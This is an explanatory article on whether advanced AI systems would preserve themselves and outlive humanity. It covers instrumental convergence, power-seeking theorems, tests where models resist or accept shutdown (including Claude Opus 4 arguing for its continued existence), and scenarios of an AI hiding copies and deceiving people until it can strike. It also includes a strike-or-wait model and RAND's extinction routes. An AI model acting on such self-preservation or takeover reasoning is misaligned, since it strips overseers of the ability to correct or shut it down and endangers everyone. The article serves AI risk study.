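# Would advanced AI systems secure their own long-term survival, and what follows for AI-caused human extinction?

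## What it means for an AI system to secure its own survival

AI-caused human extinction means artificial intelligence systems killing every human, on purpose or as a side effect of something else. AI safety researchers, who study serious harms from advanced AI and ways to prevent them, have written about the danger since the 2000s. In most of their accounts, the AI outlasts humanity. In a typical version from AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site on AI risk, the AI wipes out humanity and some time later spreads through the Milky Way, extinguishing or enclosing the stars it reaches.

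An AI could destroy humanity and then fail to survive the destruction. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made this point in an essay, noting that both sides can lose a conflict. The essay was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that advanced AI threatens everyone's life, who had written that losing to a powerful AI could look like every person on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Such an event would mean that humanity had lost, but not necessarily that the AI had won, because AI systems depend on power plants and chip factories staffed by people. If the AI systems also stopped working after humanity died out, the outcome would be joint extinction.

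Whether an AI system secures its own survival makes no difference to the people killed, but it matters for predicting what the system would do. A system that needs people to keep running has a reason to leave them alive, at least for a while. It also matters for what happens after extinction, because a planet with no people and no working machines has a different future from a planet run by machines.

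### Goals, and how far ahead they reach

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have. In the sense used here, an AI has a goal, or wants an outcome, if it picks actions because they make that outcome more likely. It need not have feelings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), warned against assuming that such systems have human drives. He thought a highly intelligent machine could have the sole basic aim of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of computing digits of pi forever.

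A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. A machine whose final goal is to compute digits of pi would want electricity instrumentally. It might also want to stay in operation, since it can't compute digits once it has stopped. Humans usually want to go on living for its own sake too. Designers could build an AI that places no final value on its survival, as Bostrom pointed out, but it could still have instrumental reasons to survive. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, including staying in operation.

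Bostrom's reasoning begins from a final goal that "extends some way into the future", and how far it extends matters a good deal. An agent's goal span is how far into the future the outcomes it cares about extend. A system that cares only about finishing a report by Friday has no reason to keep existing on Saturday, whereas the pi machine always has a reason to continue. Many possible systems fall between these two. A goal span of a month might give an AI a reason to avoid a shutdown this afternoon but no reason to build something that can run for centuries.

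Developers train a model by running it on many tasks and adjusting it according to how well it did, so they influence the time span of its goals only indirectly. Joe Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training actively penalises a model for failing to optimise for results. Training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about consequences after that period. A model might come to care about them anyway, and Carlsmith worries about models that do.

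An AI takeover is AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future, whether or not they kill people. A reader who replied to AISafety.info's account thought literal extinction unlikely even after a misaligned AI had taken over, though takeover and extinction are often presented together. Control also does not require independence from people. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote that it is plausible that AI systems could have firm control of the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks.

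### Five things that might survive

Unlike a person's survival, an AI system's survival can mean several things, because of how these systems work. Training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces a very large file of numbers called the weights. Computers load this file and run it, often in many copies at once, with each copy handling its own conversation or task.

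"The AI" can mean one running copy, though even this meaning is imprecise. The philosopher David Chalmers, in a lecture announced in Lehigh University's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argued that a chatbot's user talks to something tied to the memory of the conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. "The AI" can also mean the stored model file, which outlasts any running copy. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. A retired Claude model therefore still exists after it stops running.

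What survives could also be the system's goals, which a quite different system might hold. It could be the system's line of successors, where a successor is a later AI system that an AI builds, trains or turns itself into. Or it could be the whole population of AI systems, possibly from several developers and with conflicting goals, much as "humanity" includes everyone.

*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) gives exact conditions under which a running process, a set of weights, a goal and a model lineage would each end. The table adapts these conditions and adds a matching one for the population.

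| What might survive | What ends it | What it can outlast |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | The process stops, even if someone saves its record and replays it | The loss of other copies |
| The stored model | No copy of that exact file exists anywhere | The shutdown of every running copy |
| The goals | No system pursues them any more | The deletion of the model that first had them |
| A line of successors | The line has no members left | A change to any one member, even to its goals |
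| A population of AI systems | No AI system still works | The end of any one line |

Suppose that the pi machine has trained a successor that has the same final goal and computes digits ten times as fast, but there is hardware for only one of them. The engineers propose to delete the older system, including its stored model. If that system cares only about digits, it should let them. Its running copy and stored model would be gone, but its goal and its line would continue in the faster machine. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* has a similar case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself to leave the stronger one in control. The wiki lists this among rare exceptions to the rule that AIs protect themselves. It is an exception if survival means that the machine survives, but not if it means that the AI's goals do.

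Now suppose that the engineers offer to spare the older machine but retrain it to play chess. The hardware would stay on and the product would keep its name, but by the machine's present standards this is much the worse offer, because it would never compute another digit. Bostrom called the protection of final goals, as an instrumental motive, in a sense "even more fundamental than survival". Software can move between bodies and make exact duplicates of itself, so the survival of any one body may matter little to it. He imagined populations of programs that swap memories and skills so freely that only their final values distinguish them. Self-preservation therefore means action by an AI to keep itself, its copies or its goals in existence.

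The older pi machine's consent to deletion depends on its trust in its successor. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who wrote some of the earliest papers on the subject, acknowledged that spreading copies makes the loss of any one of them less serious. But he thought each copy would usually still want to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. If the older pi machine suspects a flaw in its successor's training, it therefore has a reason to resist deletion.

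Researchers can get existing models to make these distinctions in their answers. Hao and Ho trained several versions of each of five openly available models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, after filtering out every wish, intention and value judgment. They then asked the models about a maintainer who wants to shut the model down, delete its weights and hand its work to an identical system running elsewhere. Versions that had learned to identify with their goal approved of the plan in 95% of responses, compared with 74% for those that identified with their weights and 11% for those that identified with a single running process. The untrained models approved in 47%. When the replacement was an unrelated system, approval fell to 18% among the versions that identified with their weights.

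The models made these choices in made-up scenarios, just after their trainers had told them what they were, so the choices are weak evidence of what a more capable AI would identify with if nobody told it. They do show that a model can accept or reject the same shutdown depending on what it takes itself to be. Anthropic reported something loosely similar without any such training. In fictional tests, its model Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when the replacement would not share its values. This suggests that both existence and values affected its answers, though the tests do not cleanly separate the two.

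What an AI counts as its own survival strongly affects what it will do, but not whether AI has outlived humanity. AI has outlived humanity if any AI systems still work after the last person has died, even if the AI that began the killing has lost its original goals or its model file no longer exists. If all that remains is model weights on a disk in an unpowered building, with nobody left to load them, then AI has gone extinct along with humanity.

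### Three conditions for outliving humanity

AI systems could outlive humanity by their own efforts only if survival were one of their goals or necessary for another goal. Without such a goal, they might keep running for a time by luck, but they would have no reason to prepare for a world without people.

They would also have to be able to run without people by the time people die. In Cotra's sense, AI systems are self-sufficient if they have the machines, power and factories to keep running and copying themselves even if every human died. An AI clever enough to operate a power station through robots would still not be self-sufficient if nobody had yet built the robots. Cotra judged in January 2026 that AI systems clearly lacked the necessary capabilities. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed about how long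 that will last. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is nearly imminent, while Lee believes it might never happen.

The AI systems would also need long-run persistence, which means that they or their successors survive for centuries or longer. Being self-sufficient on one particular day does not guarantee this, because parts wear out and mines run dry. Cotra added the threats of heat and pollution from the machines' own industry, and of geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that can damage power grids. Her definition of self-sufficiency already includes persistence, since it requires that the AIs could go on making copies "indefinitely". It seems better to define the two separately, because a combined definition cannot distinguish the case where machines run smoothly for thirty years after the last human death and then fail.

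An AI can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others. A network of automated mines and factories might be able to run for a thousand years without having any desire to do so. An AI with a strong and lasting desire to survive might still depend on a few hundred engineers in Taiwan for its chips.

An AI is aligned to its own survival if its choices serve its persistence, which takes competence as well as motive. An AI that wants above all to survive, but kills the people who maintain its power supply before it can replace them, will shut down because it planned badly. A superb planner that doesn't care whether it survives lacks the motive. An AI also doesn't qualify just because others preserve it, as a company has done with the weights of a retired Claude model.

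Writers can disagree about whether AI systems would want to survive, whether they could, or both. There are four main positions, some of which are compatible. The first is that AI systems would preserve themselves and outlast us. This view has roots in Omohundro (2008), who argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown and copy itself unless its designers took special precautions. The second, which AI Impacts defends, is that an AI that killed everyone without first securing everything it needs to run would probably destroy itself too. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues for the third, that an AI need not care whether it survives. The fourth is that an AI could want to survive, outlive all humans, and still fail later.

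## The case that AI systems would preserve themselves and outlast us

The case that AI systems would preserve themselves starts from the idea that survival is a means to other goals. Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, put it as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," a line the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in his essay for Human Progress. A robot that chooses its actions by whether coffee arrives has a reason to stay plugged in, even if it doesn't fear death, because the coffee won't arrive if somebody unplugs the robot on the way.

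### From a goal to a reason to survive

In full, the argument has four steps:

1. The AI has a goal whose success depends on what happens later.
2. Success is more likely if the AI is still running, with the same goal, than if it has stopped.
3. The AI can work this out, and it acts on what it works out.
4. The AI therefore has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and will act on it unless resisting would do the goal more harm than good.

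The argument supports instrumental convergence because none of its steps depends on what the goal is. Bostrom combined this idea with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that we can infer little about a system's final goals from its intelligence. If both claims are right, we can predict some of the means a very capable AI would use even though we can't predict its final goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such AIs to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel.

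Omohundro had reached a similar conclusion in 2008 using microeconomics. According to Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Omohundro expected any efficient goal-directed system to try to become more efficient, stop others from changing its goal, acquire resources and avoid destruction. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and by a drive he meant a "tendency which will be present unless specifically counteracted" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*).

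The second step is that the strength of an AI's reason to survive depends on how much its survival improves the chance of achieving its goal. Suppose the coffee has a 99% chance of arriving if the robot keeps running and a 10% chance if it doesn't, because somebody else might notice that the cup is missing. The robot then has a strong reason to avoid being switched off. If a colleague is already bringing coffee, and the chance without the robot is 98%, resisting shutdown is hardly worth the trouble. A misaligned AI with strange goals is likely to be in the first situation, since nobody else will pursue those goals. Misalignment therefore strengthens the AI's reason to survive and also makes its survival more dangerous for everyone else.

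People who expect AI to outlast humanity are thinking of systems with open-ended goals. A robot like the coffee robot will not outlast us, because its goal ends when the cup is on the table. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would care about anywhere from a hundred to ten million odd things, and that no amount of matter and energy would ever satisfy some of them. Just one of these open-ended goals would give the AI a reason to continue indefinitely.

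*The Problem*, first posted in February 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that we should expect AI to have lasting goals. Companies want AI that can finish long, difficult projects, and this takes a disposition to find a way round each unexpected obstacle. MIRI regards that disposition as essentially the same thing as having a goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which replans at once when an opponent interferes and always plays at full strength. On this view, an AI with the goal of moving a ball up a hill would treat a person in the way much as it treats a wall. It would also treat its own shutdown, or any attempt to give it a different goal, as an obstacle.

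Some philosophers reject the inference that an AI that persists at a task also has a stake in what happens after the task ends. Even if they are wrong, the four steps show only that the AI would have a reason to preserve itself. How far it would act on that reason depends on what it is able to do and what it would risk by trying.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

The claim that almost any goal would give an AI system reason to preserve itself is about the proportion of goals, which for a long time nobody had worked out. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory, and a small decision tree is enough to show how it works.

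Suppose an AI can either accept shutdown or stay on. If it accepts shutdown, it enters an "off" state that it can never leave. If it stays on, it can settle permanently into one of three other states, A, B or C. A goal is a ranking of these four final states from best to worst. There are 24 possible rankings, and each state comes first in six of them. An AI that heads for the final state it ranks highest will therefore accept shutdown under six goals and stay on under the other eighteen.

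The imbalance grows with the number of things the AI could do if it stayed on:

| Final states open to the AI if it stays on | Possible rankings | Rankings with "off" at the top | Share favouring staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 362,880 | 9/10 |

Turner and his co-authors proved their result by swapping the positions of "off" and A in every goal that ranks "off" first. The swap gives each of these goals its own partner that favours staying on, so at least half of the rearrangements of any goal favour avoiding shutdown. In a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the figure to three-quarters for a small example much like this one, where "off" can be swapped with three states instead of one and each goal that favours shutdown therefore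 has three partners. For the video game Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can reach thousands of end states, they suggested that perhaps one goal in a million would favour dying at once.

In these papers, "power" means how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If each final state in the example gets a random value between 0 and 1, an AI that is off gets 1/2 on average, while an AI that is still on can pick the best of three states and gets 3/4 on average. Staying on therefore counts as seeking power, even if the AI only wants to sit in state B forever. Shutdown is special because it is irreversible. A robot with a goal elsewhere has no reason to avoid the middle of a room, since it can idle there and then leave, but it can't leave shutdown to pursue that goal.

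The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is over how much of it carries over to real systems. Four assumptions matter most.

First, the agent is a perfect optimiser. It has a fixed reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state, and it finds the best possible plan in a finite world that it can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expected the main conclusions to generalise. Later work has relaxed the assumption somewhat. The 2022 paper covers a broad class of decision-makers that someone could redirect from one goal to another. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), whose work *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises, argued that an agent is also likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned one of the many goals that fit its training. But according to the same summary,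 Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained systems optimise. If he is right, a theorem about the best plan for a reward function may be a poor guide to a system that was only shaped by that reward during training.

Second, the agent is patient. The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. An agent that cared only about the next moment would compare just the two next states at the fork, and half of all goals would favour shutdown. This is the mathematical form of the earlier point about goal span, because a shorter span makes the options further down the branch worth less.

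The third assumption is that every rearrangement of a goal counts equally. But engineers try to pick good goals rather than random ones, and they could in principle pick one of the six that rank "off" first. Turner and his co-authors conceded this, adding that it may still be hard to specify a goal that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. How worrying the count is therefore depends on how well developers can give a system the goals they intend. If a trained system's goals are largely an accident, as MIRI thinks they will be, the count is a fairly natural starting point, but it is much less informative about a system that has been successfully trained to accept shutdown.

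Finally, "off" counts as a single outcome. An AI that cares about the world beyond itself might distinguish being off in a clean building from being off in a dirty one. If it could choose among three such outcomes before shutdown, each branch would have three final states and the goals would divide evenly between the branches. The theorems require the "on" branch to contain at least a copy of the choices on the "off" branch. That seems reasonable for an early shutdown that the AI hasn't prepared for, but less reasonable for one that comes after it has arranged things to its liking.

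Turner and his co-authors showed that patient optimisation normally leads agents to avoid shutdown in many simple environments, even without a human-like instinct. They concluded that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible", but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when such agents would disempower others. The agents in these models never have to maintain the computers they run on, so the theorems address whether an AI would resist being shut down, but not whether it could manage without the people who operate it.

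### Survival by selection

AI systems might also come to preserve themselves without working out that survival is useful. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that evolution could produce this trait in AIs much as it did in animals. He took three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks gave web browsers as an example that met them. People abandoned Internet Explorer as it fell behind, Chrome spread, and Microsoft built its next browser on Chrome's underlying technology.

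AI agents would meet the conditions too. Armies, companies and private users want different agents for different jobs. Developers build new versions from old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse datasets and designs that worked before. Customers keep some products and drop others, and rivals copy the successful ones. Small differences in how often people retire agents can add up. Suppose half of all agents are slightly harder to get rid of, and owners retire 5% of these each month but 10% of the others. If no new agents were added, those that are harder to get rid of would make up about two-thirds of the remaining agents after one year and seven-eighths after three.

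Hendrycks described several ways an agent could become hard to remove. It might convince its overseers that an off switch makes it less reliable. It might become embedded in power grids, financial systems or people's private lives until removing it is too disruptive, or take on human traits that make its users feel sorry for it. He called such behaviour selfish, meaning that it spreads the agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, counts an AI as selfish if it puts many people out of work, even if it doesn't know what a human is.

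Boudry and a co-author replied that this argument relies on the wrong kind of evolution. Wild animals reproduce if they survive, but farmers choose which cattle breed, which is why cattle are docile. Boudry thinks today's AI development is much more like farming, because people choose which systems to copy and favor the friendly, cooperative and obedient ones. They have even bred chatbots to be obsequious.

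As a description of the present, this seems more accurate to me than a struggle for survival would be.

 

Hendrycks expects companies to check their AI systems carefully at first, then drop the checks after months or years in which nothing needs correcting, because checking is slow and competitors have stopped doing it. People can also select AI systems only for qualities they can see. Being useful helps an AI product spread, but so does appearing useful, and a buyer may not be able to tell the two apart.

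Boudry and Hendrycks disagree less than they first appear to. Boudry concedes that AI systems could "go feral" if they escaped human control and copied themselves in the wild, and that any that survived millions of rounds of such selection would resist attempts to switch them off. He thinks self-replicating AIs should probably be banned for that reason. He and Hendrycks disagree mostly about how long people will go on deciding which AI systems get copied.

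Selection is also weaker evidence that AI would outlast humanity than that it would resist shutdown. Selection favors whatever spreads under present conditions, and AI systems now spread by getting people to run them. An agent that flourished by making itself indispensable to its customers would lose that advantage if they died. Selection also doesn't favor traits because they will be useful later. Hendrycks gives the example of Nazism, which spread rapidly from mind to mind and then led millions of the Germans it was supposed to benefit to their deaths. An AI would therefore prepare for a world without people only if something planned for that world.

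### From the ability to win to the ability to last

Holders of this view expect the AI to plan for its own survival. They argue that any AI able to defeat humanity would have to be an exceptionally good planner, and even an ordinary planner would notice that computers need electricity. MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do. Such a nation would be unlikely to plot against everyone who ran its power stations without planning how to keep the stations running.

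An AI that acts on the four steps has the same reason to end its dependence on people as it has to prevent shutdown, because a power cut after the last engineer has died would stop it as surely as an operator with an off switch. If Anyone Builds It sketches how an AI might do both. The AI first avoids alarming anyone. It puts copies of itself where a search would miss them, such as in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. It hires people who don't know about one another to do small, innocent-looking jobs, until it controls its own supply chains and factories. It removes humanity's ability to interfere only after that. The supplement distinguishes independence from durability and predicts that the AI would want both, so that neither a pandemic nor a nuclear explosion could threaten its power supply.

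MIRI likewise expects a superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively. On this account, waiting protects the AI by improving its chances of winning and giving it time to replace the workers it depends on.

Some of the ways AI systems could defeat humanity would also give them the industry they need to survive. In one of MIRI's scenarios, an AI builds self-replicating machinery so fast that waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within months, although it never set out to kill anyone. By the time people die, the machines are already running mines and factories. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could win by coming to rival human civilisation in numbers and resources. AI systems that had won in this way would already have much of what they needed to carry on, although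 they might still rely on human workers for some of it.

MIRI mentions engineered microorganisms among the tools that a superintelligence might favour, because small things are quick to build and test. But an engineered disease could kill people without leaving behind a single working factory, so the AI's survival would depend entirely on its having foreseen the problem and waited. This scenario relies most heavily on the inference that an AI able to defeat people would also be able to survive without them. That inference is persuasive for an AI that is better than people at everything, but much less so for one that is brilliant at biology and mediocre at running a supply chain.

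If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that waiting is also risky, because people may build a second superintelligence with different goals while the first AI prepares. The first AI doesn't control when that happens, and the supplement concedes that this deadline could force a young AI to act prematurely. Such an AI might understand that it will need new chips in ten years and attack anyway, because it expects to lose everything to a rival if it waits. Whether it then outlived its victims would depend on how much of their industry it had replaced.

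## The case that killing everyone would also destroy the AI

An AI that attacked before it had replaced human industry might not have long to finish replacing it. AI Impacts points out that the electric grid contains countless parts that break, and that people have to make and fit the replacements. The AI's chips would fail more slowly. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, lasts about five to seven years. After that the AI would need new ones, which come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each stage of the chain has only a few important firms, scattered around the world. Their engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, so an AI that had read everything published about chipmaking would still lack some of it.

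AI Impacts calls killing everyone in these circumstances a form of potential murder-suicide. The argument relies on instrumental convergence rather than rejecting it, since an AI's reason to survive is also a reason not to kill the people who keep it running. (AI Impacts accepts that the argument has no force against an AI without long-term goals.)

*The AI apocalypse myth*, a blog post, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same dependence. It describes AIs and people as symbiotic and predicts that a superhuman AI would cooperate because it needs people more than they need it. It also argues that any AI that attacked anyway would have to fight the other AIs, most of which would prefer to keep existing. This adds to AI Impacts' argument because other AIs might defend people even if the attacker didn't care about its own survival. But as a reader pointed out, they would have this reason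 to defend people only while humanity's death would destroy them too.

Other readers objected that the post treats AI's current dependence on people as permanent. One compared AI to Uber, which tried to develop driverless cars even though it needed human drivers to make money. The post's author agreed in the discussion that AIs will eventually stop needing people, and hoped that they would be compassionate by then. That hope is about the AIs' goals, and the argument that AIs depend on people gives no support for it once the dependence ends.

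### Ways around the dependence

AI Impacts' own conclusion is narrower and covers only an AI that kills everyone before it can support itself. The objections AI Impacts considers are about how an AI might become able to support itself.

AI Impacts grants that a very capable AI might work out how to run everything, but replies that the AI couldn't be confident of its ability without trying, and that if it killed everyone before trying, it would be staking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as ours would not remove the problem, because most people have such hands and few could make a chip without long training.

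This argument gives better grounds for thinking the AI couldn't be confident of surviving than for thinking it couldn't survive. It also assumes that the AI would have to take over the existing system more or less whole. Some critics imagine a much smaller start, in which everyone has died but one AI with the abilities of a brilliant human scientist survives and controls two robots. It runs on a chip connected to a solar panel, so it doesn't need the grid. Whenever the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself, and the robots can also build more robots from scrap. One defender of the dependence argument had said that power would fail within weeks, but after noticing the solar panel agreed that such an AI could rebuild, slowly and painfully. However, salvage only postpones the need to make chips, and the scenario assumes robots that can already do skilled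 repair work.

The AI could also test its skills before attacking. AI Impacts replies that such tests would be much easier to detect than deception. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, since the evidence lies in its reasoning. It is easier to tell whether the AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid, because these activities need buildings, machinery and deliveries.

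This reply is weak because people can see an AI practising without finding it suspicious. If companies ask AI systems to run factories because it is cheaper, the systems get their practice openly and their customers pay for it. AI Impacts considers whether people might ask an AI to prove it could recreate itself, for instance by designing von Neumann probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves), and calls this an obviously dangerous request. But a request to automate one warehouse or power station would not look dangerous, and a few thousand such requests might teach an AI many of the same skills.

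Finally, the AI could enslave or persuade the people who have the skills it needs until it learned to do without them. AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult because the AI would need all the relevant people, who live in many countries and may have little in common politically. Persuading a small group of its choosing would be much easier. But most workers in a supply chain don't need to know who is at the top or agree with their aims, as long as they keep coming to work. If the AI can arrange that, it survives, and so do the workers, at least for now. So even a successful plan of this kind supports AI Impacts' main claim that killing everyone at the outset would be a mistake.

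One reader complained more generally that AI Impacts had made no effort to "think from the AI's perspective". The reader accepted that a power-seeking AI would need the Earth to stay hospitable to humans for some length of time, but wanted to know how long. The reader thought that finding out would require imagining being the AI and wanting to solve these problems, and that AI Impacts had missed obvious partial remedies because it hadn't tried to do this.

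The complaint seems fair. AI Impacts tends to stop once it has identified an obstacle, but an AI whose survival was at stake would look for ways to reduce it. For example, if the AI needed only a tenth of the world's chips at a time, it could store the rest. If idle chips didn't age, chips that last six years could then keep it running for about sixty, giving it time to learn to make more. It could also settle for older and simpler chips, or keep a few thousand engineers alive. None of these measures would make the AI self-sufficient, but together they could turn near-certain failure into a gamble that some AIs would take.

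### Striking now or waiting

Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on the alternative. Suppose that an AI values only lasting, and must choose between killing everyone now and waiting until it can run without them. Three probabilities settle the matter:

- *s* is the chance that the AI lasts if it kills everyone now.
- *q* is the chance that something stops it while it waits, such as a shutdown, a retraining that removes its goals, or a rival AI.
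- *w* is the chance that it becomes self-sufficient if nothing stops it.

Waiting works only if nothing stops the AI and it then becomes self-sufficient, which has probability (1 − *q*)*w*. The AI therefore strikes now if

*s* > (1 − *q*)*w*.

Suppose an AI still depends heavily on people, so that *s* is only 0.05, but would probably become self-sufficient in time, so that *w* is 0.9. If it has a 30% chance of being stopped, waiting gives it a 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 chance of survival, far better than striking. If it has a 95% chance of being stopped, waiting gives it only 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so striking is slightly better, even though it would destroy the AI nineteen times out of twenty. The AI depends on people equally in both cases, but this dependence deters it much less when it is likely to be stopped anyway, because it has less to lose.

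The AI is indifferent between striking and waiting when *q* equals 1 − *s*/*w*. With *w* still at 0.9, the threshold moves like this:

| Chance of lasting after striking now | The AI strikes if its chance of being stopped is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 5% | 94% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 45% | 50% |
| 80% | 11% |

On these numbers, heavy dependence on people is a strong deterrent, since an AI in the first two rows holds back unless it is almost sure to be stopped. This protection weakens as robots and automated factories spread, and an AI near the bottom of the table would attack with very little provocation. An AI that holds back at first may still attack once it no longer needs people.

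An AI that is pessimistic about becoming self-sufficient would also attack at a lower risk of being stopped. If *w* is 0.1 instead of 0.9, an AI with a 5% chance of lasting after an attack strikes once its chance of being stopped passes 50%. This assumes that self-sufficiency is the only way to last. If the AI thought people might maintain it indefinitely, it should include that chance in *w*, which would raise the threshold.

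The AI's best choice also depends on how long it would have to wait. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that something stops it. Its chance of lasting ten years is then 35%, but its chance of lasting thirty is only 4%. With *s* at 0.05 and *w* at 0.9, an AI that needs ten years to replace human workers should wait, and one that needs thirty should attack early. Greater difficulty in replacing people therefore lowers the AI's chance of surviving an early attack, but it also gives people and rival AIs longer to stop the AI if it waits.

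The numbers are invented, and a real AI would probably care about things besides its own survival. Still, there is some reason to doubt that *q* would be small. *But why would the AI kill us?* and *If Anyone Builds It* both raise the danger of a second superintelligence, a danger that would exist even if nobody suspected the first AI of anything.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a similar choice but leaves out the AI's dependence on people. The AI collects the same reward at every step for as long as it runs. While it cooperates, there is a fixed probability at each step that people shut it down. It can instead confront them, taking a one-time penalty to end the threat of shutdown for good. Saklakov assumes that the confrontation always succeeds and that the AI then runs forever.

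Suppose that the AI has a 1% chance of being shut down at each step and values each step's reward 1% less than the previous step's. Cooperation is then worth about 50 steps of reward, and confrontation is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses in the conflict. The AI should confront people unless it would lose more than about 49 steps of reward in the conflict, nearly as much as it could expect from cooperating.

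The result changes if the AI can break down once nobody is left to repair it. If its chance of failing permanently after the confrontation is 1% per step, the same as its earlier chance of shutdown, confrontation is worth about 49 steps of reward before subtracting any losses from the confrontation, slightly less than cooperation. At a 5% chance of failure, it is worth only about 16 steps. Killing the operators removes the risk that they will switch the AI off but adds the risk that it will break down without them, so the AI gains only if the second risk is sufficiently smaller.

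Saklakov's AI gains nothing by waiting, so its best plan is to confront people at once or never. But an AI that is gradually gaining robots and factories becomes more likely each year to survive an attack on people, which gives it a reason to cooperate now and attack later.

People can respond as well. Saklakov argues that if the AI would lose nothing by confronting people, and both sides know this, no stable peace is possible, and either the AI attacks or people shut it down first. In the strike-or-wait model, frightened people raise *q*, which can push a dependent AI into an attack it would otherwise have put off. The prospect of such an attack gives people more reason to be frightened.

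States already face this problem with one another. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so two states might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

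An AI could misjudge its own chances in a similar way. If it has never run a chip factory, it has little evidence about how well it would do, and it might put *s* at 0.6 when the true figure is 0.05. AI Impacts gives untested skills as a reason for the AI to hold back. A cautious AI would agree, but an overconfident one would attack, and people would die because it overestimated what it could do without them.

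### RAND's extinction scenarios

AI Impacts asks whether an AI would survive after killing everyone. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, raises the possibility that an AI would also have to survive most of the killing to complete it.

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for a counterexample. They asked whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, so a collapse of civilisation that left survivors did not count. They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change as possible means.

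Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, it would not kill everyone. People are too numerous and too widely dispersed for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Disease was a more serious possibility. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening. The AI would have to find those communities and infect them or kill them some other way.

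Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's report, in which the team could not rule out extinction by disease. The team also considered the gases a true extinction threat that could falsify its hypothesis, although it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in releasing them.

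The team also identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction: extinction as an objective, control of the relevant physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer wrote that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of the four.

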